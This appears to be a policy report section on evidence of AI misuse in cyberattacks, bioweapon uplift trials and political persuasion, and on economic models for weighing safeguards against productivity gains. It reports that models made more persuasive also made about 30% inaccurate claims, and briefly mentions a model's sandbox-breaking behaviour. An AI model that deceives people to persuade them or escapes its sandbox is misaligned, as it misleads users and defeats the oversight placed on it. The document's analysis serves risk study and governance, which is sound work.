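AISI's Zero Energy test showed that AI can attack computers, but there is no good estimate of the damage from real attacks. The best public evidence comes from developers, who can see what attackers ask their models to do. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them had used AI to write malware or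 other attack tools.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes individual cases up to August 2026. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Suspected affiliates of the extortion gang ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another break-in, attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

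These cases had real victims, but we can't use them to measure how much harm misuse does overall, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones and says they are not typical. It tries to estimate how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of each attack, but it has no comparison group. Anthropic's investigators think some of these campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. They are well placed to judge, but ShinyHunters was known for large data thefts before these attacks.

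In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities as low. They knew of no evidence at the time that criminals had used open-weight models for this, and they assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers. Open-weight models are now only months behind the frontier, so defenders can't count on that advantage for long, and the 2024 rating is out of date.

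### Biological and chemical weapons

For these weapons, researchers measure capability because there are hardly any attacks to count. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial. In summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks modelled on the work of making a virus. All could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading AI models, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

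*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested similar models only on written and computer tasks. Two other relevant trials are a 2024 study of attack planning, listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), and an expert trial that Anthropic reported with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

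| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 planning study | 15 teams | Planning an attack on paper | No significant uplift |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Written and computer tasks | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Anthropic | 33 biologists with PhD-level training | Written virology plans | Average score of 0.64 with AI, 0.37 without |

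AI helped novices a great deal with desk-based tasks but did not significantly help them finish in the laboratory. The laboratory result is weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because only nine people finished, four with AI and five without. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from about 0.25 to 2.6. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps. A later analysis by Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated a 1.4-fold benefit, though its range included no benefit.

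One explanation for the poor result is that novices lacked the practical skill that comes from laboratory experience. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' conversations and notebooks and found another, which is that the models had often given wrong advice. On one task, only 29 people in the AI group had used the right materials and method, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded at the bench. The success rate had looked like 21% because 56 people appeared to have chosen the right materials. 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes found in the advice.

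Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) also argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is weak protection, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The 2025 trial is good evidence that the models of the time did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it can't show that the same is true of the models of late 2026. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic already treats several Claude models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons.

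Help for experts may matter more than help for amateurs. An organised group can combine a model's advice with skilled staff and equipment, while a lone amateur still has to do the physical work. States may gain relatively less because they already know so much, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that even a modest improvement could be significant for them. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. However, even the best plans in Anthropic's expert trial with the earlier Mythos Preview were not fully workable. Much less is known about chemical weapons because the published trials mostly concern biology.

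Laboratory trials are also slow. Developers launched four new frontier models while the 2025 trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, but METR considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. It proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers use before each release.

### Persuasion

Researchers can test persuasion on a much larger scale, because changing someone's mind about politics is legal and takes only a few minutes. In AI Security Institute experiments published in *Science* in December 2025, nearly 77,000 people in Britain took part and 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The researchers compared participants' opinions with those of a control group and checked the accuracy of the models' claims.

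Models became up to 51% more persuasive when trained specifically to persuade, and up to 27% more persuasive when given better instructions. Tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, but about 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate. In general, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less truthful.

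This is strong evidence of capability, because the samples were large and the researchers assigned people at random, but it does not measure harm. The participants had agreed to have a conversation, whereas most people can ignore a political chatbot, and the opinions participants gave researchers may not match how they vote. Anthropic found people using Claude for influence operations in 2026, but a developer can't see how many people changed their minds because of those operations.

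### Does AI mostly replace older methods?

Sceptics argue that many of these crimes would have happened without AI. Fraudsters cloned identities and wrote convincing emails before ChatGPT, hackers already had automated tools, and much of the biological information models provide is on the internet. The early evidence on weapons supported this view, since the 2024 planning study found no significant uplift. Even in 2025, fraud with no known link to AI made up nearly 96% of the losses reported to the FBI.

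This is a good reason not to attribute the whole $893 million to AI. If four-fifths of those losses would have happened anyway, AI added about $180 million. But if victims also recognized AI in only a tenth of the cases where criminals used it, the figure would be about $1.8 billion. Both fractions are guesses, and nobody has the data to measure them.

Replacing an older method can still increase harm if the new one is cheaper. A gang that needs fewer people to write messages can contact more victims, and a state that needs fewer analysts can watch more of its citizens. Anthropic found one operator in China using Claude to do the work of a team that compiled files on religious leaders. The state could have hired the analysts, but it might not have done so for every target.

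The sceptics' case is weakest on sexual images. A teenager who uses an app to undress a classmate would probably not have learned Photoshop to do it. The sceptics' case is stronger on investment fraud, where large criminal businesses existed before generative AI. Their case on cyberattacks was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because AI agents have since carried out much of the work in real break-ins.

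### Why are the numbers so poor?

Many victims never report what happened. AARP thinks the FBI's figures probably cover only a fraction of the true losses, and official survey data suggest that victims in England and Wales report fewer than one in seven frauds. People whose sexual images are circulating may be ashamed, afraid of the offender or unaware of the images.

Developers count only the misuse they detect. A company that improves its monitoring will ban more accounts, which can look like a rise in misuse, and a company that barely monitors will appear to have no problem. Calculating a rate of misuse from Anthropic's 832 banned accounts would require knowing how many accounts it checked and how many attackers it missed.

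Incident collections have similar problems. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Schwab and colleagues, but it mixes misuse with accidents. An event such as the break-in at Hugging Face would increase the count even though nobody set out to cause it. Schwab and colleagues also cite research showing that neither California's frontier law nor the EU's AI Act has a way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. A fraud that takes $100 from each of 10,000 people does $1 million of damage but might never appear as one serious incident.

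Past records are least useful for judging the risk of rare catastrophes. If nobody has carried out an AI-assisted biological attack in the four years since ChatGPT's release, the true rate could still be as high as about three attacks every four years, at 95% confidence. Even a perfect record would not show the effect of models released last month.

Forecasts can partly fill this gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would double their estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. Their estimates moved closer together after they saw the 2025 laboratory results and each other's forecasts. But forecasters could agree and still be wrong, and there are too few outbreaks to check their estimates against.

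### Who holds the missing evidence?

Developers of closed models can see what someone asked for, what the model refused and whether the person tried again, but they rarely learn whether a crime followed. Police forces and fraud agencies have victims' reports and can seize a suspect's computer, but they often don't know which model the suspect used. Intelligence agencies may know that an apparently civilian laboratory works for a weapons programme, which a developer could only guess.

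Several of Anthropic's cases show how little one company can see or stop. In one, a reseller gave biologists access to Claude in places where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. In another, a consultant used Claude to design a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models, so banning the account did not shut it down. Anthropic's biological cases involved working scientists, and the company does not claim that they meant any harm. When people run open-weight models on their own computers, no developer has any records of that use.

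Companies and states would learn more about the harm from misuse by combining what they know. A useful report from a developer would give the type of misuse, how far the person got, any known harm and how much activity the company had checked. A public body could match these reports with crime records, share urgent warnings between companies and publish totals without details that would help attackers. National crime surveys could add questions about AI at little cost, which would reach some victims who never go to the police.

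The public body would need strict limits on what it collects, because many of the people in Anthropic's surveillance cases appeared to work for governments. A system that gave every state access to users' conversations could help governments like those using Claude to track dissidents. Reports should normally leave out names and full conversations, and police should need a warrant to get them.

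## How can misuse risks and productivity gains be weighed against each other?

The usual method is to compare the harm a safeguard would prevent with the benefits people would lose because of it. This works fairly well for common crimes such as fraud, where investigators can estimate the losses. For rare disasters, the answer can depend on a probability that nobody knows to within a factor of ten. Companies and regulators therefore also use simpler rules, such as holding a model back if it does too well on a test of dangerous skills.

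### Expected value

The expected harm from a risk is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. A safeguard is worth having if:

share of risk removed × probability of harm × size of harm > share of gain lost × size of gain

Suppose a new model would add $10 billion a year to the economy but could also help someone cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. A safeguard would halve the chance of the disaster. It would also block some legitimate work, which would reduce the gain by 2%, or $200 million a year.

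| Yearly chance of the disaster | Expected harm | Harm the safeguard prevents | Gain it loses | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $50 million | $200 million | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $500 million | $200 million | Yes |

If the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, the safeguard costs four times what it saves. At 1 in 1,000, it saves two and a half times what it costs. It breaks even at 1 in 2,500. Such disasters are too rare to tell from past records which row is right.

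Counting common harms can make the decision easier. If the same safeguard also prevented 30% of an extra $1 billion a year in fraud, it would save $300 million a year and be worth having even if the disaster were impossible.

The cost of a safeguard can also change. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic says are as strong as the previous model's. If the $200 million cost in the example fell by 55%, the break-even point would move to about 1 in 5,600. By contrast, OpenAI's new controls add about 20% to the computing it needs during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. eWeek expects this to reduce profit margins and make it harder for newcomers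 to build frontier models.

### What the sum leaves out

Adding up harms and benefits in dollars hides who gains and who loses. A teenager whose classmates share a fake sexual image of her gets nothing from a software company's faster coding. The winners could compensate the victims, for example through a levy on AI revenue, but they rarely do, and money can't repair every kind of harm.

The sum also leaves out how easily people can correct a mistake. A developer can loosen an overly strict filter the next week, but nobody can get back the weights of a dangerous model once they are published. When people expect to learn more, it is worth giving up some benefit to keep the option of changing course.

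A developer that calculates correctly may still make the wrong choice for society, because it doesn't pay for all the harm. Suppose the developer in the example keeps half of the $10 billion gain and is worth $100 billion. The safeguard would cost it $100 million a year. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the safeguard would save the developer only $50 million a year, since a company can't lose more than it is worth. The developer would leave out the safeguard, although society would be $300 million a year better off with it.

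### When is it best to adopt AI gradually?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built a mathematical model of how fast an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be dangerous. It makes four main assumptions:

1. Each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one. The new one improves faster.
2. The new technology may have a hidden danger. If it does, a disaster will reveal it at some unknown time.
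3. After a disaster, any sector using the new technology suffers continuing damage, which is greater the more capable the technology is. Some sectors can switch back to the old one, but others are stuck.
4. Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that there is no hidden danger.

A sector should switch to the new technology when:

extra output now > current chance of a disaster × chance of being stuck × total loss if stuck

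As people become more confident and the technology improves, more sectors pass this test. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should switch first, and adoption should typically start slowly and speed up later.

In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that the new technology has a hidden danger. If it does, the disaster comes after 20 years on average and leaves half of the sectors using the technology unable to switch back to the old one. The damage is one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance of a hidden danger falls to about 8%. With the old technology growing at 2% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new one grows at 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

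A better technology can spread more slowly because the damage grows along with it. At the example's 4% discount rate, a loss that starts at $1 a year and grows forever at 2.6% is worth about $71 today. If it grows at 3.8%, it is worth $500. The extra delay therefore depends heavily on the assumption that stuck sectors would never recover. When the damage is smaller than a sector's output, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

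Two other assumptions favour delay. The first is that the old and new technologies start out equally good, so switching brings no gain at first, whereas generative AI is already much better than older methods at some tasks. The second is that people learn about the danger at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use could increase the risk, or could teach people more, which would be a reason to experiment in a few sectors. Their 20% figure is also debatable, because they doubled experts' median estimate of existential risk, about 10%, to cover lesser disasters.

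The argument that companies adopt AI too fast is more robust, because it assumes only that they pay for just part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, with dangerous uses spreading early because they are profitable. Disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A uniform tax on AI use would slow adoption without correcting the order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe can do better than leaving companies alone. They call this a sandbox, although it is closer to a temporary ban than to the supervised trials that regulators offer startups.

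In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) argue that taxes have another weakness. Developers disagree about the risks, and a regulator can't see what each one expects. A developer that wrongly believes its model is safe will expect to pay little tax on harm and will release the model anyway. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a limited trial, then use the results of any trial to decide whether to release or withdraw the model. This approach suits closed models better than open-weight ones.

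### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Acemoglu and Lensman count damage as lost output. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of human extinction people should accept in exchange for faster growth. In the simplest version, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and each year of using it brings a fixed chance of killing everyone. It is worth continuing as long as:

yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life < yearly growth

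Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or roughly six times that person's annual consumption. At a yearly risk of 1%, the cost is 6% of consumption and the gain is 10%, so people should carry on. At 2%, the cost is 12%, which exceeds the gain, so they should stop immediately. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", but they show how a small change in risk can reverse the answer.

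Even at 1%, people should stop eventually, because life becomes more valuable as they get richer. How soon depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal:

- If doubling people's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, they should continue for 40 years. They would become 55 times as rich, with a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way.
- If doubling their consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter, they should stop after four and a half years. They would be 57% richer and would have run a 4% risk.

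The intuition, from a set of slides by Jones (2025), is that people need more years of life to enjoy what they already have, not a fourth flat-screen television.

Another version of the model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the start. It also includes the possibility that AI helps people live longer. The table shows the largest risk of extinction worth accepting when the alternative is a world without advanced AI in which consumption grows by 2% a year.

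| Value of an extra dollar after consumption doubles | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a half | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| A quarter | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| An eighth | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the two lower rows, even unlimited consumption justifies little extra risk, because consumption can improve people's lives only up to a limit. Halving the death rate, however, would double life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200 and raise the acceptable risk above 25%. That result depends almost entirely on AI extending life this much, which no previous technology has come close to doing.

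Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In the most cautious case with unlimited consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 2.6% to 0.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk to 91%, because so many future people would live longer.

Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would disagree, because extinction would also end every future generation. Jones's model also leaves out work that could reduce the risk. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", since the danger depends on how companies build it and how societies govern it. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. But Amodei needs only the weaker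 claim that careful work can lower the risk, which is enough to make waiting worthwhile in some cases. Jones accepts that it may be best to delay until further work can't make AI any safer.

The two economic models treat fast growth differently. Under Jones's basic rule, faster growth is a reason to continue developing AI, because the rule assumes that it doesn't make AI more likely to kill everyone. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster growth is a reason to wait when the damage is large, because they assume that a more capable technology does more harm. Their assumption seems more realistic for misuse, since attackers can use the same capabilities as defenders to find flaws.

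### How much should society spend on safety?

A later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of them. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than GDP per person of about $85,000.

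The main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would cut the risk to 0.67%. The calculation counts only the lives of people alive today.

Jones then ran ten million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs, but zero in the other third, mostly because the risk was tiny or the spending achieved too little.

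The effectiveness of spending is the hardest part to believe. One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion, more than eight times what private investors put into generative AI in 2024. METR already finds that skilled staff are scarcer than money for laboratory trials, so the first few billion dollars would probably do far more good than the last hundred billion. Jones's figures are a poor guide to a budget, but they are still a strong argument for spending much more than governments do now, because even a small fraction of 1% of GDP would be far larger than AISI's budget.

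### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A developer deciding whether to release a model next month can't wait for economists to agree. Most leading companies use capability thresholds, which are levels of skill that trigger stronger safeguards. METR's comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found them in nine companies' policies.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches the "High" threshold before deploying it. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026). Such thresholds are easier to apply than an estimate of expected harm,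 but someone still has to judge whether the risks have been sufficiently reduced.

A risk threshold directly limits the probability and severity of harm. For example, a rule might forbid a release that would raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries use such limits. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In Britain's nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

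Many industries require risk that falls between two limits of this kind to be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. The test favours caution, because a safeguard that costs slightly more than it saves would still be compulsory. In the first row of the worked example, the safeguard costs four times what it saves, and a regulator would have to judge whether that is grossly disproportionate.

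Jones's cautious figures look rather loose compared with industrial limits. A one-off 1.9% risk of death equals the risk a person would face over 190 years at the upper British nuclear limit. But limits also vary by industry and country. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

Risk thresholds have two advantages over capability thresholds. They use the same units for every danger, so a company can see whether it is being much stricter about biology than about hacking. They also reflect how many people want to misuse a model and how good society's defences are, which a test of the model's skill can't measure.

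Their great weakness is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using both:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Map the steps by which a model could lead to that harm.
3. Work out what level of skill would push the risk over the limit without further safeguards.
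4. Use that level as the capability threshold, and rely mainly on it when deciding whether to release a model.

Although the uncertainty remains, this moves the argument to before the company has a finished model to sell. It also forces the company to explain why it set its threshold where it did.

### Giving defenders a head start

Staged release is a compromise between releasing a model to everyone and withholding it. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber in November for a small number of approved customers. OpenAI says in its *GPT‑6 Cyber* announcement that it trained the model to find exploitable flaws while staying within limits that security researchers set. Google had released a cyber model for trusted defenders in September, and Executive Order 14409 provides for early access by trusted partners.

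OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, calls the present a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protections before advanced hacking skills become widely available. The window is short because open-weight models have been catching up in hacking skill within about four to seven months, so it is of little use to an organisation that takes a year to update its computers.

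Staged release can be expensive. In the worked example, withholding the model from everyone for two months would lose a sixth of the first year's gain, or about $1.7 billion, which is more than eight times the yearly cost of the filter. Giving some users early access recovers part of that. The loss is smallest for a specialised hacking model, which most people don't need, and much larger for a general model that could help millions of people with ordinary work.

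The method also works better for software than for biology. A company can often repair a flaw within days of finding it, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best. A short head start would help biologists much less, so a developer would need stronger filters or a longer delay.

According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Anthropic has gone further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. The pause reduces the chance that criminals will misuse the new models, but it doesn't protect against accidents inside the company, which can still use them.

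### The precautionary view and the cost of delay

People who favour precaution argue that when a mistake could be catastrophic and permanent, developers should have to show that a model is safe before they release it. In their view, this requirement is justified if the probability of a disaster could plausibly be high and waiting would help researchers reduce it, even if nobody knows the exact probability.

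The opposing argument is that waiting also does permanent harm, because people die while treatments are on hold. These deaths attract less attention than a disaster because nobody knows who would have lived. Amodei, who wants AI development to slow down, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

The risks and benefits can both be counted in lives, so a rough comparison is possible. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If AI would eventually halve that number, a six-week delay would lead to about 580,000 more deaths. On average, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than about 1 in 14,000. Someone who thinks careful work could cut the risk by a full percentage point should clearly want the delay, and someone who thinks the risk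 is negligible should oppose it.

The comparison probably overstates the harm of a short delay. Clinical trials take years, and a six-week wait for a new model needn't postpone a drug by six weeks, because scientists can keep using the models they already have. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of a delay, unless the whole industry takes part and uses the time for safety work.

The income lost to a delay depends on how much AI raises productivity. Delaying all of the gain by one month would cost the US about $17 billion over ten years under the forecast of a 0.7% gain in that time, and about $225 billion under the forecast of 9%. Delaying one new model for testing would cost far less, since businesses could keep using the others.

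Uncertainty about the rules can discourage innovation even when it causes no delay. Gans (2024) cites a study of medical implants, in which patenting fell by 35% after it looked as though the courts might extend product liability. The lost innovation could include safer implants as well as dangerous ones. A regulator can reduce such losses by publishing its tests and deadlines in advance, without making the tests easier.

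The argument about delay is therefore strongest against open-ended restrictions on useful, low-risk work. It is much weaker against a few weeks of testing for a model that might help someone build a weapon, especially if the developer can release a version without the dangerous capability in the meantime.

### Who should decide?

At the moment, companies mostly decide for themselves how to weigh misuse risks against productivity gains. At OpenAI, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. These people know the models well, but their company profits from a release and would pay for only part of the damage from a disaster.

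Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk limits, and leading companies have asked for more government involvement. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). OpenAI also wants mandatory national safety rules based on a model's capabilities, and supports four California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors.

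Governments are slow, as Amodei points out, but a legislature doesn't have to rewrite the law for every new model. It can decide which kinds of harm matter most and how much risk to allow, then leave a regulator to update the tests.

Technical experts can estimate how many deaths a rule would prevent, but they have no special authority to say how much economic growth is worth one death, and the public won't agree on that. In Jones's model, poorer people should accept more risk for growth than richer people, because extra consumption does more for them. The staff of AI companies and regulators are mostly well off by world standards, so their attitude to risk may be a poor guide to everyone else's. A disaster could also kill people in countries that had no say in the decision.

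Public consultation can bring some of these disagreements into the open. America's nuclear regulator consulted the public when it set its safety goals, and an AI regulator could do the same with questions that don't require technical knowledge, such as whether halving a particular risk justifies a month's delay. It should settle the answers before a company presents a model for release, because once the test results are in and billions of dollars depend on them, the regulator will be strongly tempted to accept whatever risk they show.
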